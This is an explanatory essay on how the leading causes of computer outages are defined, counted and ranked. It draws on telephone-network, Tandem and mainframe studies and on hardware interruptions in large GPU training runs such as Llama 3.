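# How the main causes of computer failure have changed, and how to classify failures of AI systems

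## What counts as a failure, and how causes are counted

A computer system can stop working because a component burns out, a program runs a faulty instruction, a technician unplugs the wrong board or a digger cuts a cable. The most common cause has changed over time. In the 1950s, machines stopped mostly because parts wore out. In later studies of particular systems, the leading cause was variously software, operators, networks or the power supply. Hardware is again the leading cause in the very large computing jobs that train AI models.

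People who count the causes of computer failures have not all counted the same thing. Anyone who claims that most outages come from software has decided what counts as an outage, what counts as a cause and how to add up the outages. A different decision on any of these can change which cause ranks first.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) presents definitions that followed more than two decades of committee work on terminology. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. From here on, *outage* means a failure in which the service stops or becomes unusable.

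Suppose a programmer writing the software for a telephone switch reserves a table for 1,000 calls in progress but forgets to make the program check whether the table is full. This defect in the code is a fault. It can lie dormant for years, because nothing goes wrong until a 1,001st call arrives while 1,000 are in progress. The program then writes the new entry past the end of the table, overwriting a number that belongs to another part of the program. The fault is now active, and the switch's memory contains an error. The error is latent until someone or something detects it. A minute later, the program tries to use the damaged number and crashes. The failure is that callers hear no dial tone.

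Faults often don't lead to failures. The program may never read the damaged number again, or may overwrite it with a good one. A second processor may take over when the first crashes. Engineers call it *masking* when a system uses redundancy, retry or repair to hide a fault from its users and prevent a failure. A study of failures therefore covers only the faults that caused one.

The chain also repeats at each level. The crashed switch is a fault in the network that contains it, and the network may route calls around it or may fail too. An investigator who stops at the network will write "switch failure" in the log. One who examines the switch will write "software", and one who asks how the defect survived might write "inadequate testing". All three are right, which is why the word "adjudged" belongs in the definition. Avižienis and colleagues add that later examination often shows that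 a system failure involved several coexisting faults.

### Availability

The usual summary of how well a system runs is its *availability*, the fraction of time in which it delivers service. The older studies compute it from the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR), which runs from the failure to the restored service:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray, a researcher at the computer maker Tandem, wrote that conventional, well-managed transaction-processing systems failed about once every two weeks. He described a typical outage of ninety minutes. Staff need a few minutes to notice the trouble, and the operator spends about five more saving a copy of the system's state for later analysis. The operating system and the database take several minutes each to restart, and a large network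 of terminals can take an hour.

Two weeks is 20,160 minutes, so the availability is 20,160 / (20,160 + 90), or about 99.6%. That amounts to about 39 hours of lost service a year. Either halving the repair time or doubling the time between failures would raise availability to 99.8%. A system that goes down once a year for 39 hours also has 99.6% availability, but users would hardly consider the two systems equivalent. The formula also doesn't account for when outages happen, although Gray noted that they usually come at times of peak demand.

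Large systems can be partly down. Gray calculated that if 90% of a database is available to 90% of the terminals, the system is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, available. Weighting outages by how much of the service and how many users they affect also makes it harder to determine which cause is worst.

### Sorting the causes

Most studies sort failures into a few categories. *Hardware* covers broken or worn parts such as discs, boards and processors. *Software* covers defects in programs. *Operations and maintenance*, also called *operator error*, covers mistakes by the people who configure, run and repair a system. *Network* covers lost connections between machines, and *environment and power* covers fire, flood, heat, storms and problems with the electricity supply. Some studies add overload or deliberate attack.

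These categories overlap. A faulty software update is both a software problem and a human error. In Europe, telecoms operators report serious incidents to national regulators, who pass summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The agency's report on the 188 incidents of 2024, *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), lists faulty software changes under "human errors" in 13 cases and under "system failures" in others. Both placements are defensible, but either category would grow if the regulators moved all such incidents into it.

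Beyond the boxes themselves, four choices decide which cause comes out first.

An investigator has to choose which systems and failures to study. Telephone companies in the United States had to report outages that affected more than 30,000 customers, so smaller outages never entered the national record. Most EU countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, which may explain part of any rise in the number of incidents. Investigators also discard cases. Gray excluded 59 of his 166 failures before calculating the percentages that later writers quote. The excluded failures came from systems with new products that still had early defects, or with discs that had no duplicate.

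It also matters who reports a failure. Gray used reports that reached the manufacturer, and he thought these covered only about half of all failures and most often missed those caused by customers or their surroundings. A legal duty to report helps, but the company whose service failed still writes the explanation.

Then there is the number of causes per failure. Gray assigned one. If a machine went down while someone was doing maintenance on it, he put the failure under maintenance, and he admitted that the evidence was usually circumstantial. By 2000 the American telephone reports had separate entries for a *root cause*, which created the potential for an outage, and a *direct cause*, which set it off. A latent software defect might be the root cause and a technician's slip the direct one. The European system allows one root cause and any number of technical causes. A storm that brings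 down power lines and cuts cables until a mast's batteries run flat goes into the record under natural phenomena, with heavy wind, cable cut, power cut and battery depletion all listed. This is richer, but the entries no longer add up. For 2024 the four leading technical causes under natural phenomena sum to 1,054 million lost user-hours, in a category whose total is 605 million. (Whether "human error" should count as a cause at all is a separate dispute, taken up with the work of human operators.)

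The fourth choice is what to add up: outages, time or people. One well-documented case shows how much can turn on it.

### One telephone network, three rankings

The American outage reports went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator. Kuhn (1997), in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*, classified two years of them, from April 1992 to March 1994. The network was available more than 99.999% of the time in that period but still had 303 large outages. For each one, Kuhn multiplied the number of customers affected by the length of the outage in minutes to get *customer-minutes*. The table gives his counts and customer-minutes, with shares calculated from them. The last column is the number of outages multiplied by their average length, regardless of how many customers were affected.

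| Cause | Outages | Customer-minutes (millions) | Hours of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error by company staff | 77 (25%) | 2,349 (14%) | 192 (11%) |
| Error by other people | 73 (24%) | 2,416 (14%) | 438 (26%) |
| Hardware | 56 (18%) | 1,211 (7%) | 149 (9%) |
| Software | 44 (15%) | 356 (2%) | 87 (5%) |
| Acts of nature | 32 (11%) | 3,124 (18%) | 442 (26%) |
| Overload | 18 (6%) | 7,527 (44%) | 337 (20%) |
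| Vandalism | 3 (1%) | 111 (1%) | 23 (1%) |

The companies' own staff caused the most outages. Outsiders caused nearly as many, and 64 of their 73 outages were cut cables. Ranking the causes by customer-minutes instead moves overload from sixth to first and acts of nature from fifth to second, while company staff drop from first to fourth and software from fourth to sixth. Acts of nature and outsiders are nearly tied for first when causes are ranked by hours alone.

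The order changes because the outages differ so much in size. The average software outage lasted about two hours, while the average overload lasted nearly nineteen and affected more than twice as many customers. That comes to roughly 8 million customer-minutes per software outage and 418 million per overload. According to Kuhn, software outages were short because designers devoted about half of the code in a telephone switch to detecting and correcting errors, operators watched the switches around the clock, and a restart often restored service, at least temporarily. A severed cable needs a repair crew, and cable cuts lasted almost six hours on average.

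Kuhn attributes 44% of "downtime" to overload, but that figure is a share of customer-minutes. Measured in hours, overload accounts for about 20%. He also warned that the overload numbers are not strictly comparable with the rest. A cut cable disconnects every customer reported, but an overloaded exchange keeps the calls already in progress and turns away new ones, and the companies still reported every customer it served. Kuhn regarded overloads as expected failures, since telephone companies could have built more capacity and had settled on a balance between dependability and cost.

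Without the overloads, acts of nature account for the most customer-minutes, about a third of the remainder. Two natural disasters produced nearly half of that third. If they are also excluded, the two kinds of human error rank highest again, with outsiders slightly ahead of company staff. The ranking by customer-minutes therefore depends on 20 of the 303 outages. The ranking by count is less sensitive to individual outages, but it gives a two-hour software fault the same weight as a hurricane.

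The choice of categories also affects which cause ranks first. Kuhn sorted outages mainly by who or what did the damage. If they are sorted by the part that failed, using his subheadings, cables account for the most outages. Cable maintenance, cable cutting, natural damage to cables and failed cable components add up to 87 outages, more than any category in his own list. Power, which has no category of its own in his scheme, would have 44, the same number as software. Of the 44 software outages, 31 happened while the software was in recovery mode, which suggests that something else had already gone wrong. Another analyst might have classified some of those under the earlier problem.

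Another defect of customer-minutes is that an outage at 2 a.m. counts as much as one at 2 p.m., an objection that appears on a lecture slide in USENIX's *Failure Data*. The alternative is to count *blocked calls*, the calls that people tried to make and could not. In *Lessons from the PSTN for Dependable Computing*, Enriquez, Brown and Patterson counted blocked calls for 179 outages from the year 2000, alongside the two measures that Kuhn had used. Company staff were the largest cause on all three measures, with 38% of outages, 33% of customer-minutes and 40% of blocked calls. The ranking of the other causes depended on the measure. Hardware caused 30% of outages but 19% of customer-minutes, well behind outsiders, and acts of nature caused 8% of customer-minutes but 1% of blocked calls.

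The choice of measure doesn't always change which cause ranks first. Overload caused the most lost customer-minutes in Kuhn's study, but only 1% of them in the later study by Enriquez and colleagues. It is hard to tell how much of this drop reflects a better network, because the later study left out four reports as outliers and another twenty as incomplete, and a few very large outages can dominate total customer-minutes. Blocked calls are also an imperfect record of how outages affected users, since companies sometimes estimated them from the traffic they expected at that hour.

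In the European figures for 2024, as in Kuhn's thirty years earlier, different causes ranked first by number of incidents and by user-hours lost. System failures, a category that includes both hardware and software, accounted for 113 of the 188 incidents, and natural phenomena for only 25. But natural phenomena accounted for 605 million lost user-hours, against 548 million for system failures. A year earlier, system failures ranked first on both measures, with 61% of incidents and 88% of user-hours lost, while natural phenomena accounted for only 72 million user-hours. The share of incidents barely changed between the two years. The ranking by user-hours reversed mostly because of floods and wind, and because system failures led to far fewer lost user-hours than the year before.

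### Failure rate and failure share

All the percentages so far are *failure shares*, the fraction of all failures, or of all lost time, due to one cause. A *failure rate* is the number of failures from one cause per unit of operation, such as per machine per year. For all causes together, the rate is the inverse of the MTBF. To calculate a rate, an investigator needs to know how much the systems ran as well as how often they failed. Gray had this information for more than 1,300 system-years of operation. The outage reports Kuhn used describe only the failures.

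Rates and shares can move in opposite directions. European regulators reported 32 incidents of human error in 2023 and 35 in 2024, but the share fell from 21% to 19% because total incidents rose from 156 to 188. Annual counts are only a rough stand-in for a rate here, since the thresholds changed. The effect is larger in user-hours. The time lost to human error rose from 181 million user-hours to 402 million, while its share rose from about 5% to 23%. The share rose mostly because losses from system failures fell to less than a sixth of the previous year's. Even if human error had caused the same loss in both years, its share would have more than doubled.

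## How removing one cause makes another dominant

When engineers get rid of one cause of failure, every other cause takes a larger share of the failures that remain. Suppose a system can fail from n causes, and let r stand for the failure rate of each, in failures per system per year. Then

share of cause i = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

A cause's share of failures can therefore grow while its rate stays the same. If engineers eliminate a cause with share s, every other cause's share grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). The remaining causes keep their order, so eliminating the largest cause makes the second largest the new largest. The mean time between failures grows by the same factor. Eliminating a cause of 42% of failures makes it about 1.7 times as long, while eliminating a cause of 18% makes it about 1.2 times as long.

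### Tandem's outages in 1985

Gray's study of Tandem's machines supplies rates for the formula. Tandem built its NonStop computers with spare modules that took over when another module failed. Gray examined 166 failures, including a fire and a flood, that customers reported over seven months from more than 2,000 systems. This was one failure for every 7.8 years that a system ran. He excluded 59 of the failures and classified the other 107 by cause.

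| Cause | Share | MTBF (years) | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 42% | 31 | Maintenance 25%, operations 9%, configuration 8% |
| Software | 25% | 50 | Tandem's programs 21%, customers' programs 4% |
| Hardware | 18% | 73 | Discs 7%, communications controllers 6%, other parts 5% |
| Environment | 14% | 87 | Power 9%, communications lines 3%, facilities 2% |
| Unknown | 3% | – | – |

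Maintenance here means repairing or adding hardware and software, often while the system is running. Configuration means choosing versions of the hardware, software and microcode that work together. Gray was amazed that the staff reported only 41 fatal mistakes in more than 1,300 system-years, although he was sure they had made many other mistakes that the machines tolerated.

Gray estimated that Tandem never heard about half of all failures, and that reporting varied by cause. He believed that customers reported nearly every failure that Tandem had caused, but only about 75% of hardware failures and 30% of failures in their own programs. He calculated that adding the missing application failures would raise software's share from 25% to 30%. But if all his estimates hold, software's share falls to 17%. The 107 reported failures would represent about 214 real ones, of which hardware would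 have caused about 26 and software about 37. Administration, the environment and unknown causes would account for the remaining 70% or so. Gray chose not to correct the table and presented the numbers as though the reports were accurate.

### A worked example

Software's MTBF of 50 years is a rate of 20 failures per 1,000 system-years. The four known causes in Gray's table add up to about 77 failures per 1,000 system-years, so software's share is about 26%. Suppose Tandem improves its hardware and simplifies administration until each causes a quarter as many failures, and leaves the software unchanged.

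| Cause | Rate before | Share before | Rate after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 32.3 | 42% | 8.1 | 19% |
| Software | 20.0 | 26% | 20.0 | 47% |
| Hardware | 13.7 | 18% | 3.4 | 8% |
| Environment | 11.5 | 15% | 11.5 | 27% |
| All four | 77.5 | | 43.0 | |

Software becomes the leading cause, with 47% of failures, although it fails no more often than before. The environment's share also nearly doubles, although the number of fires and power cuts is unchanged. Systems are much more reliable overall, running for about 23 years between failures instead of 13. A manager who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that the software had got worse.

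For software to reach 62% of failures with no change in its own rate, Tandem would have to cut the combined rate of the other three causes to about a fifth of its former level.

### Tandem's outages in 1989

*A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (Gray, 1990) found that software caused 62% of reported outages and system operations another 15%. A version of the abstract quoted in Pu's (1990) Usenet announcement of the census dates these figures to 1989. According to Huang's notes on several field studies, *Causes and impacts of failures and failure behaviors*, hardware and maintenance together fell from 50% of outages to 10%.

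Customers were still under-reporting operations and environmental outages. Gray judged that, under any reasonable correction for this, hardware faults and hardware maintenance were no longer a major source of outages. Software still appears to be the largest cause, because operations would match it only if operations caused four times as many outages as customers reported and no software outages went unreported.

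Gray wrote that software "necessarily becomes the dominant cause" as the other components become more reliable. That follows from the formula only if software improves more slowly than everything else and no other remaining cause is more common. Tandem's 1985 data meet the second condition. Without hardware and maintenance, software accounts for 42% of the remaining failures, operations and configuration for 29%, and the environment for 24%. The formula therefore predicts that software would come first once hardware and maintenance failures became rarer. Removing those two causes doesn't raise software's share to 62%, so either the other causes also became rarer or software failures became more frequent.

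### Three baselines for the same year

Later writers disagree about software's initial share of failures. Gray's table for 1985 puts it at 25%. Huang's summary of the census shows it rising from 33% to 60%. Nørvåg (1999), in *An Introduction to Fault-Tolerant Systems*, reports a rise from 43% in 1985 to over 60% in 1989, while hardware's share falls from 30% to 10%. Software's share grew by less than half if the baseline is 43%, but more than doubled if it is 25%.

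The 43% is probably a misdated figure for 1987. Gray also tallied Tandem outages in 1987, and attributed exactly 43% to software, 19% to hardware and 13% to maintenance. Nørvåg's 30% for hardware is close to the 32% for hardware and maintenance combined, although he lists maintenance separately. If this is right, software's share rose in steps through the 1980s, and Nørvåg's comparison starts partway through that rise.

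Huang's 33% is harder to trace. Gray may have put back the 59 failures he had left out of the 1985 table, though this doesn't quite fit the numbers. Most of these came from early defects in new hardware and software, so including them would raise the shares of hardware and software and lower the environment's. But for software to reach 33% of all 166 failures, and hardware and maintenance together 50%, about 65 of the excluded failures would have to belong to those categories, and there were only 59.

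He may instead have moved configuration from administration to software. Software's 25% plus configuration's 8% is 33%, and operations alone is 9%, which matches Huang's starting figure for operations. But hardware and maintenance would then total 43% in 1985, whereas Huang has 50%. Neither explanation accounts for all three of Huang's numbers. Still, a change of sample or categories is enough to move software by eight points within a single year's data, even if nothing about the machines differs.

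### Did software get worse?

Huang's notes give software an MTBF of 30 years at the time of the 1989 census, which helps to separate its failure rate from its share of failures. Whether that rate rose or fell after 1985 depends on which failures the 33% baseline covers. The 1985 table with immature products removed gives an MTBF of 50 years, which suggests that software failures had become two-thirds more frequent by 1989. If the baseline instead covers all 166 failures, the 1985 MTBF was about 24 years, and software failures had become less frequent.

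The table below gives failures per 1,000 system-years on both assumptions. The 1989 column follows from software's 30-year MTBF and the census's shares.

| Cause | 1985, after exclusions | 1985, all 166 failures | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 20 | 42 | 33 |
| Hardware and maintenance | 33 | 64 | 5 |
| Operations | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| All causes | 82 | 128 | 54 |

Whether the rate of software failures rose or fell depends on which of the two baselines is used. Under both, the rate of hardware and maintenance failures fell by at least five-sixths, and the total rate fell by a third or more. Operations failures grew from 9% to 15% of the total, although their rate rose only slightly under one baseline and fell by about a third under the other.

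Even on the baseline that shows software's failure rate rising, most of the increase in its share came from declines in the other causes. If software had stayed at 20 failures per 1,000 system-years while everything else fell to its 1989 rate, software's share would still have risen from 26% to about 49%, which is 23 of the 36 percentage points it gained in reaching 62%. On the other baseline, software's share rose even though its failure rate fell. Huang's view that software "didn't improve" lies between the two. The evidence therefore supports the claim that software became dominant mainly because hardware and maintenance failures fell, but it leaves open whether software itself got somewhat better or somewhat worse.

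A steady failure rate would have been an achievement, because the amount of software was growing. According to Gray, Tandem supplied about 4 million lines of code in 1985, and the volume was increasing by about 20% a year, fast enough to double by 1989. If it did, failures per line of code fell on either baseline.

### Different systems, different leading causes

Engineers who studied systems other than Tandem's found different leading causes. The table below sets Gray's two tallies for Tandem beside figures for telephone switches, mainframes and commercial systems in Japan. Toy published the AT&T figures in 1978, and the Bellcore figures are Ali's, from 1986. Bellcore was a research company that served the regional American telephone companies, and Northern Telecom was a Canadian maker of telephone switches. A dash means there is no separate figure.

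| System | Hardware | Software | Maintenance | Operations | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T switches | 20% | 15% | – | 65% | – |
| Bellcore | 26% | 30% | – | 44% | – |
| Northern Telecom | 19% | 19% | – | 33% | 28% |
| Tandem, 1985 | 18% | 26% | 25% | 17% | 14% |
| Tandem, 1987 | 19% | 43% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Mainframe users | 45% | 20% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Japanese commercial users | 75% for hardware, software and maintenance together | | | 11% | 13% |

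Operations is the leading cause in all three sets of telephone figures, hardware is the leading cause for the mainframe users, and software is the leading cause for Tandem in 1987. The Japanese figures don't show which cause leads, because they combine everything for which the manufacturer might be responsible into one number.

Some of the contrast comes from how the failures were categorized. The telephone companies had no separate category for maintenance, so they presumably counted technicians' mistakes during repairs under operations. In Tandem's 1985 figures, software is narrowly the largest cause if maintenance and operations are counted separately, but a distant second if they are combined. Combining them and leaving out environmental causes makes several of the systems look similar. Human activity then accounts for 49% of Tandem's failures in 1985, 46% of Northern Telecom's and 44%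 of Bellcore's, and hardware for 21% to 27%. AT&T's switches still differ, with 65% attributed to human activity. That figure probably includes cases where the switch's automatic recovery failed, and another analyst would have classified some of those as software failures. The AT&T and Bellcore figures also appear to be shares of downtime rather than of outages, which would give long outages more weight.

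The mainframes still differ after this adjustment, with hardware at 53%. An obvious explanation is masking. Telephone switches and Tandem machines had duplicate hardware that could take over from a failed part, while ordinary mainframes had much less. Gray estimated from the failure rates of individual devices that about 50,000 hardware faults had occurred in his sample. Fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. If all 50,000 had stopped a system, hardware would have caused more than 99% of Tandem's failures.

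Gray did not think that masking had changed the ranking of causes. He wrote that Tandem's hardware, software and operations each had an MTBF more than 500 times that of conventional systems, and that the ratios among the causes were about the same in both. If so, masking would explain none of the differences between the systems in the table, because dividing every failure rate by the same number does not change any cause's share of failures. His source for conventional systems was a study by Mourad and Andrews of one IBM operating system.

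Mainframe users reported hardware as the main cause of interruptions in the same year that software reached 62% at Tandem. According to the market-research firm INPUT (1989), hardware caused 63% of interruptions on large systems, system software 16%, application software 5% and other causes 16%. Users had about 0.9 interruptions a month, including 6.8 a year from hardware and 2.3 from the two kinds of software.

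Judging by these rates and the MTBFs in Gray's 1985 table, hardware failures were about 500 times as frequent on the mainframes as on Tandem's machines, and software failures about 110 times as frequent. Tandem's design evidently reduced both, since a restarted or duplicate program can often continue after a software fault. But it reduced hardware failures by a factor more than four times as large, which is enough to turn hardware from the leading cause into a minor one. The comparison is rough, because mainframe users may have counted brief stops that Tandem customers would not have reported, and users may blame hardware for a stop without much evidence. But to remove a fourfold difference, such errors would have to be large and affect one kind of failure much more than the other.

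The comparison also shows how misleading it can be to compare shares between systems. Software caused 21% of interruptions on INPUT's mainframes and 25% of failures on Tandem's machines, but the mainframes' software failed about a hundred times as often.

Masking explains hardware's place in the rankings fairly well, but it is much less useful for explaining which cause comes first after hardware has receded. Tandem's machines relied on spare modules in both 1985 and 1987, and hardware's share was practically the same in both years. Yet maintenance's share fell from 25% to 13%, and software's rose from 26% to 43%. How often people had to touch the machines, and how easily they could do harm when they did, mattered as much as the duplicate parts.

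### Where the formula breaks down

Changing one rate in the formula while holding the rest fixed assumes that the causes are independent, and often they aren't. One common cause of Tandem outages was a double failure, in which one module was out of service and a technician then unplugged the working one by mistake. Gray classified these as maintenance failures, but without the first fault the technician would have had no repair to make. More reliable parts therefore reduce both hardware and maintenance failures, which is one reason to expect the two to decline together, as they did at Tandem between 1985 and 1989. Masking faults doesn't reduce maintenance failures in this way, because somebody still has to replace the broken part while its duplicate keeps the system running.

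Reducing failures from one cause can also increase failures from another. A Tandem study found that a high percentage of outages came from known defects whose available fixes customers had not installed. Installing every fix promptly would reduce those outages, but it would also introduce new defects and require more maintenance, which was the largest single source of failures in Gray's table. Gray described the resulting advice as a contradiction: never change the system, and change it as soon as possible. An engineer who puts a lower software failure rate into the formula must therefore also account for the effect of the fixes on the maintenance failure rate.

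One failure can also lead to others. According to Huang's notes on the census, Gray warned that a system is in jeopardy once it has started to fail. People make mistakes at a relatively high rate in those conditions, and both the complicated recovery procedures they follow and the recovery software have had little testing. Dormant faults may also appear at the same time. An outage may require both a bad disc and a later mistyped command, but a tally with one cause per outage counts only one of them. If it counts the mistyped command, preventing the disc fault would have reduced the number of outages attributed to operators.

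The census did not count time lost to planned outages, when staff stop a system to install or reconfigure something. In a Microsoft study of Windows NT that Huang also summarises, planned outages were 65% of the total and system failures only 14%. On a system like that, users would hardly notice a change in the leading cause of failure.

Finally, a larger system doesn't multiply every failure rate by the same number. Hardware faults become more frequent as a system gains parts, software faults may depend on how much work it does and how varied that work is, and administrative mistakes depend on how often people intervene. The rates in Gray's table are per system-year, which suits a comparison among systems of similar size.

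Suppose that a computation needs ten of Gray's systems to run at once, and stops if the hardware of any one of them fails. The rate of hardware failures then rises from 13.7 to 137 per 1,000 years. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that the ten systems share one site, one team of administrators and one program, so the other failure rates don't change. Hardware then causes 68% of failures, up from 18%, although every part is as reliable as before.

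## Hardware: how it receded and where it returned

Computers built in the late 1950s ran for about 12 hours before something broke, and repairs took about 8 hours. Their availability was therefore 12 / (12 + 8), or 60%. According to a 1991 survey by Gray and Daniel Siewiorek, most failures came from vacuum tubes, which burn out like light bulbs, and from relays, which are switches with moving contacts. A single machine contained thousands of these parts and needed nearly all of them to work at once.

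By 1985 hardware caused only 18% of the failures in Gray's table for Tandem. Some of the improvement came from integrated circuits, which put thousands of transistors on one chip and so eliminated the joints and plug-in connectors between separate components. Gray expected hardware to keep improving as more of the connections moved onto chips.

Engineers also found ways to correct transient faults, which make up most hardware faults. For example, a bit of memory may flip from 0 to 1 and work normally afterwards. Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each piece of data, which the machine uses to find the flipped bit and restore it. Communication equipment attaches a checksum to each message and sends the message again if the checksum doesn't match. Gray cited estimates that these methods made the time between hardware failures 5 to 100 times as long.

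### Why two modules can last a thousand years

Tandem's spare modules dealt with permanent faults. Gray wanted each module to be *fail-fast*, meaning that it either works correctly or stops. A working module regularly sends a message to show it is running, and when the messages stop, a spare takes over within seconds. John von Neumann had calculated that a machine made of unreliable parts would need 20,000-fold redundancy to run for 100 years between failures. Gray explained that von Neumann's design had no modules, so a failure in any bundle of wires stopped the whole machine. With fail-fast modules, two copies of each are enough.

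Suppose either of two modules can do the work alone. Each has a mean time to failure (MTTF), and a technician repairs a failed module in a mean time to repair (MTTR). Assume that the modules fail independently at a constant rate and that the MTTR is much shorter than the MTTF.

With both modules running, a fault in one or the other comes after MTTF/2 on average. The system then depends on the surviving module until the repair is complete, and the probability that this module also fails during the repair is about MTTR/MTTF. The pair therefore goes through about MTTF/MTTR repairs before one of them ends in a double failure, and the repairs are MTTF/2 apart:

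MTTF of the pair ≈ (MTTF / 2) × (MTTF / MTTR) = MTTF² / (2 × MTTR)

If a module fails once a year (8,760 hours) and takes four hours to repair, the pair lasts 8,760² / 8 hours, or about 1,095 years. Doubling the modules' MTTF makes the pair last four times as long, and halving the repair time makes it last twice as long.

Almost all of the benefit comes from repair. If nobody replaces the broken module, the pair lasts MTTF/2 until the first fault and another MTTF until the second, which is 18 months in this example. This requires the system to identify which module is faulty. A pair that can only compare its two answers has to stop when they differ, after six months on average, which is sooner than a single module would fail. Three modules that decide by majority vote, also without repair, last MTTF/3 + MTTF/2, or ten months.

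The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose that one module fault in a hundred disables both modules at once, perhaps because they share a power supply. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*. The pair has about two module faults a year, so a common-mode failure would happen about every 50 years, and the pair's average time between failures would be far less than a thousand years.

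Gray's field data allow a rough check of the formula. For discs with an MTBF of 10,000 hours and a "very leisurely" repair time of 24 hours, he put the MTBF of a pair at over 1,000 years, but the formula gives only about 240. Tandem's customers reported 19 failures of paired discs in about 100 million disc-hours. If all the discs were in pairs, that is one failure per 300 pair-years, or one per 815 if the 12 failures of immature products are left out. Gray's figure was therefore too optimistic, and the formula was somewhat pessimistic for these discs, probably because repairs took less than a day. Across all of Tandem's hardware, he estimated that fewer than one fault in a thousand interrupted service, which is strong evidence that using spares and repairing failed parts worked.

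### Jobs that need every part at once

A pair fails only when both modules are down. A system that needs all of its N parts fails when any one of them does. If the parts are alike and fail independently, then

MTBF of the system ≈ MTBF of one part / N

Training a large AI model is a job of this kind. Engineers divide the work among thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations in parallel. At each step, every GPU uses its share of the data to calculate corrections to the model and exchanges them with the other GPUs before continuing. If one GPU stops, the rest have to wait. Engineers replace the faulty server and restart the whole job from the last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its state.

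*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives a detailed breakdown of such stops. During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for purposes such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, and they came every 3.1 hours on average. But that is only one unexpected stop per 50,700 GPU-hours or so, which means that a single GPU, with its share of the server and network, caused one about every 5.8 years on average. Tandem's fault-tolerant systems of 1985 went 7.8 years between reported failures, which is not much longer.

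Later papers often misquote this interval. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. That number is the 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. If hardware caused 78% of the unexpected stops, as Meta wrote, the interval between hardware failures was about four hours.

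The 78% is approximate. Meta's paper lists 148 stops from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. The counts for all GPU-related causes add up to 64%, not the 58.7% in the paper. Meta also counted 32 unplanned maintenance stops as suspected hardware trouble, and Gray would probably have put those under maintenance. Hardware is still the largest cause despite these discrepancies, since software bugs caused only 54 stops, or 13%.

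The table compares this run with other training jobs. The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the time between stops. This product would be the same in every row if all GPUs were equally reliable and everyone counted the same kinds of events.

| Job | GPUs | Time between stops | GPU-years per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, GPU failures only | 384 | 3.5 to 7 days | 4 to 7 |
| K2, hardware only | 480 | about a week | 9 |
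| Solar Open | 504 | 3.2 days | 4.5 |
| OPT | 992 | about 8 hours | 0.9 |
| Meta, smaller jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Meta, estimate | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

The figures for BLOOM and OPT, two early open models, come from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week, and *TrainMover* (2024) quotes Meta's figure for 1,024 GPUs. The Solar Open row is based on 17 failures in 55 days, reported in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) by Lablup, a Korean company that helped run the cluster. The figures for the two largest jobs come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta. That paper gives 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers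 per day for the job on 32,000 GPUs, and the conversion in the table assumes eight GPUs per server.

The largest jobs stop most often, as the formula predicts. But the GPU-years per stop vary tenfold, with no clear trend by size, so an engineer can't predict how often a new cluster will stop by scaling up another cluster's rate. Meta's largest cluster would stop about every 50 minutes if its GPUs were as reliable as those in the 32,000-GPU job. The estimate of 18 minutes implies either that its parts are less reliable or that connecting several buildings causes additional problems. Rates also change over time within one cluster. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a sevenfold variation among 16,000 GPUs of an older type.

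Network links also become a problem in such numbers. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that GPUs use to exchange data, estimates that if each link between a server and a network switch had an MTTF of five years, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour.

Scientific supercomputers have the same problem. Frontier, an American machine with about 8.7 million processor cores, has an MTBF of a few hours, according to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024). That works out to one failure per core every few thousand years.

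### How the leading hardware fault changed at Meta

In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, hardware again accounted for 78% of interruptions, but a different part caused the most interruptions. The table compares this job with the Llama 3 run. Rates are interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, again with eight GPUs per server, and all shares are calculated from the counts.

| Cause | Llama 3: share | Llama 3: rate | Later job: share | Later job: rate |
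|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 35% | 1.34 | 7% | 0.17 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 17% | 0.65 | 23% | 0.53 |
| PCIe devices | – | – | 18% | 0.41 |
| Software bugs | 13% | 0.49 | 7% | 0.16 |
| Network switches and cables | 8% | 0.32 | 5% | 0.12 |
| Silent data corruption | 1% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.13 |
| All causes | | 3.8 | | 2.3 |

Faulty GPUs fell from first to fourth among the causes of failure. Salpekar and colleagues credit fixes for particular defects and a policy of quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each GPU, became the leading cause. Its share of failures rose by about a third, even though its failure rate was about a fifth lower than in the Llama 3 run. Here too, the leading cause changed because engineers had reduced the previous one.

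The failure rate of PCIe devices did rise. PCIe is the standard connection between a server's processor and its GPUs, drives and network cards. Meta's engineers had seen a negligible number of these failures in an earlier version of the job. A growing number came from a bug in the firmware (built-in software) of solid-state drives. Meta classified these as hardware failures, but an analyst classifying failures by the kind of mistake that caused them would have called them software failures.

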